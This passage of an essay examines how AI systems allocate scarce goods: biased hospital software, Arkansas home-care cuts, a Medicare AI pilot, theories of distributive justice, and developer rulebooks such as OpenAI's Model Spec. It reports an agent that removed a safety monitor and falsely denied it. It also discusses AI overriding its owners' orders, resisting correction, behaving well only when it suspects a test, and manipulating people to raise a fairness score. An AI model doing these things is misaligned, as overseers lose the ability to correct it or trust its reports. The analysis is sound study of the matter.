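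Strict ranking can still be justified. With 100 homes, the reserved shares leave 40 high-priority households without one, and some of them may be in danger. But an agency that tests its ranking in a year with many homes could be badly surprised by the results in a year with few. An AI that rationed only when supplies were very short would always face the conditions in the bottom rows of the table.

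### Predicting cost instead of need

A ranking also depends on what the score measures. The best-known error in what a score measures was in software that American hospitals used to choose which patients with complex illnesses got extra help, such as more contact with nurses. Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors studied it in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019).

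The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a stand-in for need. Sick people usually cost more, and hospitals already had the billing data. But Black patients had spent less on care than equally sick white patients, partly because they had more trouble getting it. As a result, the software gave Black patients lower scores than their health justified, even though it didn't use race as an input.

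Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with medical records from one large hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. If equally sick patients had had an equal chance of selection, Black patients would have made up 46.5 per cent of those selected instead of 17.7 per cent.

Patients had little chance of catching this themselves, because those the software passed over received no refusal they could appeal and might never have known that the score existed. The researchers found the error because they had both the scores and the records needed to check them. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

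### A computer cuts home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and getting out of bed. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state began using software that put people into categories based on an assessment, and each category had a fixed number of hours. People could see that something had changed.

Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 when Arkansas used software to set her hours. Recipients could ask for a hearing, but the decisions were hard to dispute because nobody could explain how the hours were calculated. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the case exposed mistakes in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy mistake affected hundreds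 of people, most of whom received too few hours. In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the system because officials had not properly consulted the public before adopting it.

The judge didn't rule that the hours were unfair. A correctly programmed version, adopted after proper consultation, could still have cut someone's care too far, but people would at least have had a chance to object before it took effect.

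### AI review in Medicare

In a US pilot called WISeR, private companies use AI to help review requests for treatment under Medicare, the government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Yaver (2026) notes in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that traditional Medicare has rarely made doctors ask permission before treating someone. Since 1 January 2026, the pilot has required patients in six states to get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain.

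The government pays AI companies a percentage of what Medicare saves when a request for advance approval doesn't lead to a paid claim, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that officials say advance approval reduces fraud and contains costs. Blocking useless treatment would be good for patients and taxpayers, but a refusal also saves money when the treatment is necessary.

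The programme has safeguards against this. A human clinician must review every refusal, companies with poor quality scores earn less, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. The last safeguard works only if patients appeal. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 patients and ten of them appeal and win. The company loses its payment for those ten cases but keeps the payment for the other 90, unless a lower quality score reduces it.

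Patients also need to be told about a decision before they can appeal it. In February, regulators wrote to Zyter, the company responsible for Arizona, after learning that it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for letters, some for up to 23 days, although it was supposed to make initial decisions within three days. Regulators also questioned patterns of refusals by Virtix Health in Washington state. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical reviews. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes.

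The public learned of these letters through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes a first release of about 1,000 pages in September, which included reports of patient harm. The letters to the companies came in a second release of more than 800 pages, which Cohen and Guariglia published on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (2026).

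Hanson is more cautious about the letters, which don't establish that anyone lost necessary care and cover only the first three months. The clearest figures on delay come from a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, where procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. A delay that long matters to someone in pain, though the hospitals aren't a neutral source because they have an interest in fewer checks.

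Little of this trouble is clearly the fault of AI. Late letters and a website that didn't open on time are ordinary failures of a rushed project. The payment scheme is a deeper problem and resembles the error Obermeyer and colleagues found. In both cases, money is a proxy for something harder to measure, either how sick a patient is or whether a treatment is wasteful.

### What greater capability would fix

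A much more capable system would probably avoid many of these failures. It could find an equal division of ten items, give a homeless family the same rank from one day to the next, and send 459 letters within hours. The experiments with older models provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence could do these things.

Current systems are more informative about problems that don't come from a lack of ability. The hospital software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but cost was the wrong target, and even a perfect prediction of it would have underserved the sicker Black patients. A more capable system might pursue the wrong target more thoroughly. If it earned a share of refused claims, for instance, it could learn which patients were least likely to appeal.

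A better model also can't settle a disagreement among the people it serves. Han and colleagues trained two models on people's answers about the pirates' treasure, and one of them improved mainly by copying the most common answer. A city's ten housing offices might each have a slightly different idea of fairness, so someone turned away by one could try another. If the same AI ran all ten, anyone its rule excluded would be turned away by every office.

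Experiments also can't show how a model would behave with real power. The mayor in the simulated town became fairer under a prompt that threatened dismissal, but an AI that controlled production might have no reason to take such a threat seriously. As with the tests of whether agents take resources, a capable model might also recognise that the town wasn't real.

Outsiders exposed the errors in the deployed systems because they could get the evidence. Researchers had the hospital's records, and lawyers in Arkansas and at EFF could go to court. If one AI assessed people's needs, kept the only records and decided the appeals, a sick patient it passed over could not appeal to anyone else.

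## Which distribution rule would serve everyone

A patient who appeals against an allocation has to argue that it broke a rule, so someone must first choose the rule. Several rules could be said to serve everyone, yet they lead to very different shares of the same goods. Suppose an allocator has twelve units of a good to share among Ana, Ben and Cara. Each unit gives Ana 3 points of wellbeing, Ben 2 and Cara 1, perhaps because Cara has an illness that makes everything harder.

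| Rule | Units for Ana, Ben, Cara | Points for Ana, Ben, Cara | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 12, 0, 0 | 36, 0, 0 | 36 |
| Best outcome for the worst-off | 2.2, 3.3, 6.5 | 6.5, 6.5, 6.5 | 19.6 |
| Greatest product | 4, 4, 4 | 12, 8, 4 | 24 |
| Floor of 4 points | 1.3, 2, 4, with 4.7 left over | at least 4 each | 16.7 to 26 |

To do the best for the worst-off, the allocator gives everyone the same number of points. Giving each person w points takes w/3 + w/2 + w units, so 12 units are enough for about 6.5 points each. To get the greatest product, the allocator chooses the division that makes the three people's points, multiplied together, as large as possible, which here means equal shares of the units. Guaranteeing everyone at least 4 points takes 4/3 + 4/2 + 4, or about 7.3 units, and the allocator needs another rule to divide the remaining 4.7.

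### The case for and against each rule

In the best argument for the greatest total, people choose a rule before they know who they will be. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. They would then expect an average of 12 points under the greatest total, 8 under the greatest product and 6.5 if the allocator did its best for the worst-off. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) also considers two patients with pneumonia when there is only one dose of antibiotic. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi would treat the otherwise healthy patient because the drug would do that patient much more good.

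The rule looks extreme in the example partly because Ana benefits as much from each additional unit as from the first. In practice, a tenth blanket helps a person less than the first, so achieving the greatest total usually involves some sharing. Language models also defaulted to this rule when Hosseini and Khanna asked them for an allocation without mentioning fairness.

The philosopher John Rawls objected that choosing the greatest total ignores the fact that people are separate. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* recounts his view that this rule wrongly applies to a whole society a way of choosing that suits one person. Someone may sensibly skip lunch to enjoy a bigger dinner, but Ben and Cara get nothing in return for going without so that Ana can have 36 points.

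Rawls also imagined people choosing in ignorance, but concluded that they would protect whoever ended up worst off. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, he says they have "no objective grounds" for assuming an equal chance of being anybody. They might also care little about gains above a secure minimum, and find some of the alternatives intolerable. The example fits that last point well, since the distribution with the greatest total leaves two people out of three with nothing.

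Giving the worst-off absolute priority has odd results, however. Harsanyi imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Anyone who considered only the worst possible outcome would have to refuse the Chicago job, because the plane might crash. In the worked example, if Cara gained only a tenth of a point per unit, the allocator would give her 11 of the 12 units, and all three people would end up with about 1.1 points.

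The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* gives a global version. The rule favours a world where 7 billion people each live on $366 a year over one where a single person lives on $365 and everyone else on $80,000. This example is a little unfair to Rawls, who was thinking of the worst-off group in a society, not of one person. He also measured advantage mainly by goods such as income and wealth, and an allocator who counted units instead of points would give Ana, Ben and Cara 4 units each. Rawls allowed unequal incomes that benefit the worst-off, as higher pay for surgeons might. If machines did the surgery, that reason for inequality would largely disappear.

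Maximizing the product of everyone's points is a compromise between these two rules. If anyone has zero points, the product is zero, so the allocator never leaves a person with none if it can avoid it. The allocator also doesn't need to know whether a point for Ana is worth as much as a point for Cara, because counting Ana's points double would double every possible product and leave the best division unchanged. But this is also the rule's main fault, because it means that Cara's illness doesn't affect her share, and she ends up with a third of Ana's wellbeing.

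An advantage of a floor is that people can check whether everyone has reached it. They can usually tell whether someone is cold or hungry, even if they never agree on how to compare Ana's pleasure with Cara's. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* quotes Rawls's complaint that nobody has a principled way to set the minimum and adjust it as circumstances change. If the allocator kept raising the floor until it used up all twelve units, the floor would be 6.5 points and the rule would be the same as doing the best for the worst-off. If supplies fell to six units, a floor of 4 points would be impossible, and the rule wouldn't settle who should fall short.

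Even so, a floor fits the ideals of post-scarcity best. Post-scarcity in the weak sense is a floor of basic goods, and if the floor has no conditions, nobody has to work to get them. The greatest-total rule fits worst, because in the example Ben and Cara would still get nothing if the supply grew a thousandfold. No rule on its own removes people's dependence on a ruler, who could follow any of them for years and then stop.

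### When there is more to share

The disagreement narrows with abundance only if people can have enough. Suppose wellbeing from the good stops at 12 points. Ana then needs 4 units to be fully satisfied, Ben 6 and Cara 12, or 22 altogether. Cara's points depend on the supply as follows:

| Units available | Greatest total | Greatest product | Best for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 3.3 |
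| 12 | 2 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 6 | 6 | 8.7 |
| 22 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With 16 or more units, maximising the total and maximising the product give the same division, and with 22 or more, all the rules agree. An allocator with plenty of food could therefore feed everyone without settling which theory of justice is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* (2003) defines principles of distribution as concerning goods in limited supply relative to demand, and food would no longer be in limited supply.

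Seafront houses would still be scarce, and so would anything else that people with linear preferences kept wanting more of. Harsanyi describes a case in which the dispute remains even though everyone's material needs are met. A society can use an indivisible surplus either to teach advanced mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or to give a person with a severe intellectual disability training that would help only slightly. Harsanyi thinks the mathematician should have it, while the rule of helping the worst-off favours the other person. Neither choice leaves anyone hungry, so a mistake would matter much less than it does with food. Harsanyi also thought the two theories would agree in most ordinary situations.

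Rawls's priorities also change with abundance. According to Manchester University's *Distributive Justice*, once a society can always meet basic needs, basic political and civil liberties come before further gains in goods. In the coastal town that lives on one family's parcels, the right to speak at the meeting would then matter more than a bigger parcel.

### Equal tokens and an auction

All four rules set out how well off people should end up, and people can upset any such pattern by trading. The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated this objection with an example about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. If society starts with whatever distribution seems fair, and a million people each pay 25 cents extra to watch Chamberlain play, he becomes $250,000 richer. Everyone paid willingly, but the distribution no longer matches the original pattern. Nozick also objected to the idea of distribution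 itself, because in a free society no central body hands things out. That objection would be weaker if an AI did hand things out, but the point about trade would still apply.

An allocator can let people trade if it equalizes their starting shares instead of their final ones. In 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin illustrated this with shipwreck survivors who reach an uninhabited island and each get the same number of clamshells to use as money. An auctioneer adjusts the prices until each item has exactly one buyer. The result should pass what Dworkin called the envy test, which requires that nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own.

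Suppose a gardener and a programmer have 100 tokens each, and there are ten garden plots and ten chips for sale. The gardener spends four-fifths of the tokens on plots and the rest on chips, and the programmer does the reverse. Plots and chips both settle at a price of 10 tokens, so the gardener gets eight plots and two chips, and the programmer gets two plots and eight chips. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's bundle for the same 100 tokens. Both also prefer what they bought to an equal ration of five plots and five chips. In Weitzman's comparison, unequal incomes made rationing better than prices, and equal tokens remove that inequality.

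Equal tokens aren't enough for Cara, who needs three times as much as Ana to be equally well off. Dworkin's answer was an imaginary insurance policy. The allocator estimates how much cover the average person would have bought against Cara's illness if everyone had faced the same risk. It then collects the premiums as taxes and pays Cara the amount of the cover.

Differences in talent are harder for the auction to handle. Brown (2010), in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented*, explains why Dworkin kept people's labour out of it. Other survivors would bid high for a gifted farmer's time, and a farmer who preferred to write poetry would have to spend most of their clamshells buying it back. Dworkin instead proposed insurance against low earnings, which would pay only people who can prove that they couldn't earn the insured amount. Brown objects that a less talented person who can only just earn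 that amount has to take the best-paid work available, while someone who could earn far more can choose an easier job and still live decently.

If machines did the work, most of this difficulty would disappear. Earning power would hardly matter, so the allocator could pay everyone without a test. It would still have to compensate people for illness and disability, and the insurance idea may not be fully coherent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by the economist John Roemer that no scheme in Dworkin's framework can meet four modest requirements at once:

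- No other scheme would make everyone better off.
- Extra resources never make anyone worse off.
- People with the same tastes and abilities get the same resources.
- The scheme doesn't harm the people it is supposed to help.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Dworkin's auction to AI agents that act for people. Every user would get the same amount of a virtual currency, which the agents would use to bid for things such as shared computing power, datasets and priority time slots. In one example of how agents might trade, two agents want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more.

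Equal currency might not be enough to make such an auction fair. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly with the same money, and Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which better assistants negotiated better deals for their users. The auction also leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one. A fair division can also reduce total wellbeing, a loss economists call the price of fairness. Equal shares for Ana, Ben and Cara produce 24 points instead of 36, a loss of 12. That loss is serious only if another point for Ana matters as much as one for Cara, however many Ana already has.

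### Setting the starting shares and letting markets do the rest

An allocator that wanted a different result could hand out unequal tokens. According to the second welfare theorem of economics, markets can reach any efficient division of goods if somebody first sets the right starting shares. A division is "efficient" if nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, points out that a division can be efficient in this sense even when a dictator leaves slaves just enough to stay alive. The allocator would therefore need some other way to choose a fair division before using the theorem to reach it.

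Suppose the programmer falls ill and the allocator helps by giving the programmer 150 tokens and the gardener 50. If they divide their spending as before, a chip sells for 13 tokens and a plot for 7. The programmer gets about nine chips and four plots. The allocator decides only how many tokens each person receives and does not have to plan who should have a garden.

The theorem holds under strict conditions:

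- There is a competitive market for everything, including goods for delivery in the future, and no buyer or seller can move prices alone.
- People can rank all the options, like mixtures at least as much as extremes, and don't reverse their preferences because of a tiny change in quantity.
- Some small change would always make each person better off, so nobody is completely satisfied.
- Production has no economies of scale.
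- The economy can vary how much of each good people get.
- Wealth is not so concentrated that the rich would gain nothing by taking all that everyone else has.
- The allocator changes starting shares by lump-sum transfers, which people can't increase or reduce by behaving differently.

Some of these conditions are a poor fit for a highly automated economy. Hammond notes that a few plants can serve the whole world market for silicon chips. An AI developer that charged only what each extra copy costs to produce would never recover the cost of building the model, so the allocator might have to subsidise the developer or control production directly. Abundance can also break a condition, because people who have all they want may leave tokens unspent that would make a great difference to someone like Cara.

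The condition on transfers might become easier to meet. Hammond explains that governments tax actual earnings because they can't see what people are able to earn. Such taxes discourage work, but that would matter little if machines did it. An equal payment to everyone is already a lump sum, but an extra payment for illness still depends on information that people can hide or exaggerate. Even if every condition held, the same starting shares might lead to more than one outcome, and the market might reach a worse one than the allocator intended.

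Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks what else the theorem requires once very capable AI systems take part in the economy. The June paper lists seven conditions. One is a version of the old requirement that rules out economies of scale and a taste for extremes, and a very large population can make it easier to satisfy. The other six concern matters that the classical theory could mostly take for granted:

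- The authorities have settled whose welfare counts, and don't change the answer from one setting to another.
- The law directly protects rights that no amount of goods could replace.
- If an AI system wants different things in different settings, a stable rule determines which of its wants count.
- Nobody manipulates people's preferences after the allocator has paid the transfers and before trading begins.
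- Rules or prices cover AI systems that rewrite, copy or merge themselves, unless this makes no difference to the result.
- The authorities can tell whether the result is the one they intended.

Suppose the allocator pays out the tokens on Monday and the market opens on Friday. In between, a chip seller's AI persuades gardeners that they really want chips. Every sale on Friday is voluntary, but the result no longer serves the wishes that the allocator based the shares on. Perrier doesn't object to ordinary learning, such as reading an honest review.

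Perrier proves that the standard argument for the theorem fails without these conditions, but he doesn't prove that markets would fail, and another argument might still work. The result still weakens the appeal of setting the starting shares and then stepping back. The allocator, or some other public body, would have to keep policing manipulation and checking results, which would give it a good deal of power over the market.

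### Who has a claim

Any rule must also specify whom it covers. Harsanyi and Rawls both describe people choosing principles for their own society without knowing who they will be in it. Those people could just as well not know where they will be born, and they would then want a rule that covered all living people. A company that shared its AI's output only with its own country would leave out most of the people whose resources and knowledge went into producing it.

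Future people have a claim to resources too, but they can't bid for them. Complete markets would have to include trades on behalf of everyone's unborn grandchildren and great-grandchildren, which Hammond calls "clearly absurd". If the islanders auctioned off all the land, a child born the next day would have no clamshells and no land left to buy. Dividing a fixed stock equally among endless generations doesn't solve this, because each would get almost nothing. An allocator could instead lease land for a limited time, require people to recycle scarce metals, and give each generation its own tokens.

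Animals can't bid either. *Post-AGI Economies* (April 2026) discusses the companion theorem, that competitive markets are efficient, and notes that the classical theory counts the welfare of those who choose and treats everything else as a means to it. On that view, a forest full of animals is worth whatever people would pay to keep it. Anyone who thinks animals' suffering matters in itself would have to protect them by law or appoint someone to bid for them.

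AI systems raise a different problem, because they do choose, and nobody knows whether they have any welfare. Perrier takes no position on that, but argues that the authorities must decide how to treat AI systems before anyone can use the theorem. That decision could change everyone's share. If one AI system joined Ana, Ben and Cara as an equal, each would get 3 units. If it then made eight copies of itself, each of the twelve claimants would get one unit, and the AI and its copies would hold nine. Under the greatest total, a single AI that gained 4 points per unit would take everything from Ana. An allocator that gave weight to AI systems would therefore need a limit on copying, or a rule that all the copies share one claim.

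### Why a vote may not settle it

People will disagree about all of this, and a vote may not settle it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara vote on three ways to divide the twelve units, and each cares only about getting more units.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 0 | 7 |

Ben and Cara vote for Y over X. Ana and Cara vote for Z over Y. Ana and Ben then vote for X over Z, which returns the group to X. Equal shares of 4 units would lose to all three plans, because each plan gives two people more than 4 at the third person's expense.

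The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow looked for a procedure that combines individual rankings into one group ranking. The procedure should work for any set of individual rankings and never produce a cycle. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should agree. No single person's preferences should always prevail, and the group's choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, no procedure can meet all these conditions.

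Averaging the rankings doesn't avoid the theorem's result, because rankings don't record how strongly anyone prefers one plan to another. Cara's ranking shows that Cara prefers Z to Y, but not whether the two extra units are a small luxury or essential medicine. Averaging each plan's positions in the three rankings would leave X, Y and Z tied. In other cases, adding or removing an option that nobody expects to win can change which of the others comes first.

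The economist Amartya Sen tried to solve this problem by using more information than rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* mentions measures of welfare that can be compared between people, and measures of what people are able to do and be. Lehtinen's *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* also argues for judging voting methods by how much welfare they produce. An AI with good data might measure welfare better than any government has. But somebody would still have to decide how to weigh Cara's points against Ana's, so the disagreement about rules would remain.

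Voting works better on a narrower question, such as how high to set a floor. Suppose the three agree to have a floor, but Ana wants it at 3 points, Ben at 4 and Cara at 6, and each prefers a floor closer to their own choice. Ben and Cara would vote for 4 over 3, and Ana and Ben would vote for 4 over 6, so 4 wins and there is no cycle. This is another practical advantage of a floor over a complete plan for who gets what.

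Deliberation can help people reach that narrower question. Cara might settle for a lower floor if she learned that giving everyone 6 points would use eleven of the twelve units. People who still want different floors may at least agree that they are arguing about the floor's height, which a majority vote can then settle. But discussion doesn't guarantee even that agreement, and confident speakers can dominate it.

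Bargaining gives everyone a veto, so Ana and Ben couldn't simply vote to leave Cara with nothing. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that, under some plausible assumptions, bargainers should choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal. If all three would otherwise have nothing, each gets 4 of the 12 units. If Ana owns the machines and could keep 6 units if the talks failed, while Ben and Cara would get none, she gets 8 and they get 2 each. If she could keep all 12, Ben and Cara would have nothing to bargain with.

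## Building a fair distribution rule into an AI

If Ana owns the machines and could keep all twelve units, Ben and Cara can't bargain for a share, but the AI that runs the machines could still give them some of the units. That depends on how its developers trained it. If the AI obeys Ana perfectly, it will divide the goods as she wishes. It might give Cara the most if it acts on its own idea of fairness, but people may be unable to correct it if that idea is mistaken.

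### Obedience and independent judgement

In the coastal town that depends on one family's parcels, the family might order its AI to halve the parcel of a resident who criticised them. An obedient AI would do so. An AI with independent judgement could refuse, or could even share everything equally from then on, whatever the family wanted.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander considers the more hopeful possibility that superintelligences using their own moral judgement might rule "like benevolent gods" and remove inequality, perhaps after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. Alexander doubts it will happen, because a company will always want its AI to follow the company, and a government will want it to follow the government. Even a selfless company might be unwise to try it, because nobody can be sure how well aligned an AI is, so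 people may want an off switch.

That uncertainty is the main argument for obedience. People can correct an obedient AI's mistake with their next order, while an AI that resists correction can make a mistake permanent. Testing whether an AI follows orders is also easier than testing whether its idea of fairness is sound, since people disagree about fairness.

But an off switch protects only the people who can use it. If the AI takes orders only from the family, its willingness to accept correction doesn't help a resident whose parcel the family has halved.

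Several positions lie in between. Developers can train an AI to obey within fixed limits that no customer can remove, though the developers have to foresee which limits will matter and can still rewrite them later. They can also train it to refuse without resisting. It would decline to shrink the parcel and explain why, but it wouldn't lock the family out of the storehouse or stop them from switching the AI off. The family could then do the job by hand or look for a more compliant AI, so this works best when all the available systems would refuse.

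An AI could also answer to a public institution instead of its owner. Alexander suggests checking whether developers' instructions tell an AI to side with the company or the government when the two conflict. A government could probably get those instructions changed quite easily now, which might matter enormously later. With such an AI, the residents would depend on whoever controlled the government.

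Refusing without resisting seems the safest of these for an AI that assists people, because if its judgement is bad, the worst it can do is withhold its help. It is less safe for an AI that already runs the food supply, since people may starve if it stops working.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a rulebook for how its GPT models should behave. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The highest-level rules, which OpenAI calls "root" rules, apply regardless of what anyone tells the model in a conversation.

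*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the new version's root rule about human oversight. GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or replace it, or shut it down, and must not hide relevant information from them. The same applies to people's control over future models. If GPT disagrees with a decision, it should raise its concerns through legitimate channels where these exist. OpenAI's reason is that GPT's judgement can be wrong even when it is confident.

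OpenAI has therefore chosen to have its models follow instructions within limits. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's firmest commitments, its "red lines", are unchanged. An earlier version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) lists them, and they rule out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, "targeted or scaled exclusion" or weakening people's participation in civic life. An order to halve a critic's parcel might well cross one of these lines, but an order to raise the price of every parcel probably wouldn't.

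The 2025 version also forbids a model to accumulate computing power, data or other resources as an end in itself, but lets the model consider them when they are strictly instrumental to following its instructions. That exception matters because the argument that an AI would gather resources was always that they would help it achieve other goals. Another rule closes much of this gap by prohibiting the model from acquiring resources unless its instructions explicitly authorise it. But an owner who wants more land or chips can give that authorisation, so these rules restrain an AI that gathers resources for its own ends much more than one that gathers them for its owner.

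OpenAI gives its models very little guidance on who should get what. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also opposes AI whose benefits or control belong to a few people. Yet the 2025 Spec tells the model never to try to benefit humanity directly unless someone instructs it to. This follows from the case for obedience, since a model that tried to benefit humanity on its own initiative would be deciding for everyone what counted as a benefit. But the rule also allows a landlord to use GPT to find the highest rent tenants will pay, and a charity to use it to house the sickest people first.

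OpenAI justified giving developers so much freedom partly by trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose customers in an open market. That is reasonable for a recipe app, because users can switch to another one, but it doesn't protect people in a town with only one source of food.

Under the October version, according to 日本時事新聞, GPT now needs explicit and specific permission before causing side effects that harm others more than social norms accept. But OpenAI also moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level, where users can override it, so the person who permits the harm may not be the one who suffers it. A water company could allow its AI to take more river water than towns downstream would accept, unless a higher rule or the law prevented it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, although an Anthropic model judged that it made no functional difference, given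 what users could already do.

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In a shortage that nobody foresaw, a model with good character might recognize that a lawful order would leave a town hungry, even if no rule mentioned towns or food. But outsiders can check a model's conduct against a written rule more easily than its character, and people of good character can still disagree about who should get supplies first.

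In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI also asks its models to use some judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Most decisions about scarce necessities are difficult, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

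### Do models follow the rules?

A written rule helps only if training makes the model follow it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI's Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and people can find out how closely the models match it only by using them. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. About a week before it revised the Spec, OpenAI reported a case in which an agent removed a safety monitor and falsely denied it.

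The office tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues are more encouraging, since two of the models took no shortcuts. But the tests can't show how much of that good behaviour came from a written rulebook. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one learns the rule, and then have each manage a shortage.

OpenAI also tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a test. If models obeyed this, their behaviour in tests would be a better guide to their behaviour elsewhere. But a test can't easily show whether they obey it, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would also pass.

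A model that obeys rules about power could still allocate resources unfairly. The models that Hosseini and Khanna tested defaulted to the allocation with the greatest total when nobody mentioned fairness. If a developer's rules leave out distribution, its model may still follow a distribution rule that nobody chose.

### Learning a rule from many people's judgements

Instead of writing a distribution rule, developers can train an AI on people's judgements about particular cases. They show people pairs of allocations, ask which is fairer, and fit a model that gives each allocation a score, r. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers allocation A to allocation B is

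1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The developers then train the AI to choose allocations with high scores. This has an advantage over a written rule, because people can often recognise an unfair division even when they cannot state the principle it breaks.

Problems arise when the judges disagree. Suppose 60 out of 100 want to share spare fuel equally, and 40 want to give it to people who are ill. The equal division then scores higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. An AI that always picks the highest-scoring option will share the fuel equally every time, even though 40 per cent of the judges disagreed. The scores would be the same if all 100 judges were unsure and each had a 60 per cent chance of choosing equal shares. Unless the developers record who gave which answer, the AI can't tell whether a minority firmly disagrees or everyone is unsure.

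Developers could train a separate model of each person's or group's judgements, but they would then need a way to combine those judgements, which brings back Arrow's problem. They also have to decide whom to ask, because judges who all live in warm houses may not realise how much fuel a damp house needs.

A very capable AI might also find allocations that score highly only because the judges never saw anything like them. The learned score is a stand-in for fairness, as cost was for need in the American hospital software, and the AI would search for the highest score, even if another allocation were fairer. If the AI kept learning from the people it supplied, it could raise its score by persuading them that small parcels were fair.

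### Aiming for enough

O'Neill and colleagues cite several leading AI researchers who blame misalignment on training machines to maximise a reward, and propose "satisficing" instead. In their version, the AI has to meet several thresholds at once, and doing very well on one can't make up for missing another.

Their model for these thresholds is the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks minimum standards for social needs, such as health and education, below which nobody should fall. Its outer ring marks ecological limits, such as limits on climate change and water use. O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine an AI causing a paperclip-style disaster if it is trying to get everyone between the two rings than if it is trying to maximise GDP.

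An AI that aims for "enough" has no single quantity to push to an extreme, but its target can still fail in ordinary ways. Suppose that 95 of 100 homes each need 10 kilowatt-hours a day to stay warm, and the other five, which are draughty, each need 40. Heating them all takes 950 + 200 = 1,150 kilowatt-hours a day, but the ecological ceiling is 1,000. No plan can keep every home warm and stay under the ceiling, and the AI has no instruction about which requirement to break.

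The operators might relax the floor and ask for 95 per cent of homes to be warm. The AI can then heat the 95 easy homes with 950 kilowatt-hours and stop. The remaining 50 kilowatt-hours could heat one of the draughty homes, but the AI has no reason to use them because it has met its target. An AI that maximised the number of warm homes would heat 96. Under either goal, the AI could leave the same people cold every day.

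O'Neill and colleagues say that satisficing means more than stopping once minimum needs are met. The AI would therefore need further instructions about what to do with the spare 50 kilowatt-hours and who goes cold when there isn't enough. Those instructions are a distribution rule, so satisficing doesn't remove the need to choose one.

A target for "enough" also gives an AI no reason to prefer a gentle plan to a harmful one if both meet the thresholds. The designers have to add a threshold for every kind of harm they want the AI to avoid, and they may forget some.

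### Capping resources

A cap limits what an AI can use, whatever its goal is. O'Neill and colleagues suggest limits on data centres' energy use and "compute budgets" for AI. They also want high taxes on environmental damage, so that people run the most demanding AI applications only when the benefits are large enough.

They favour caps partly because of the rebound effect, in which people respond to greater efficiency by consuming more. If an AI halved the energy needed to build a castle and people then ordered three times as many castles, total energy use would rise by half. A cap would prevent that increase regardless of demand.

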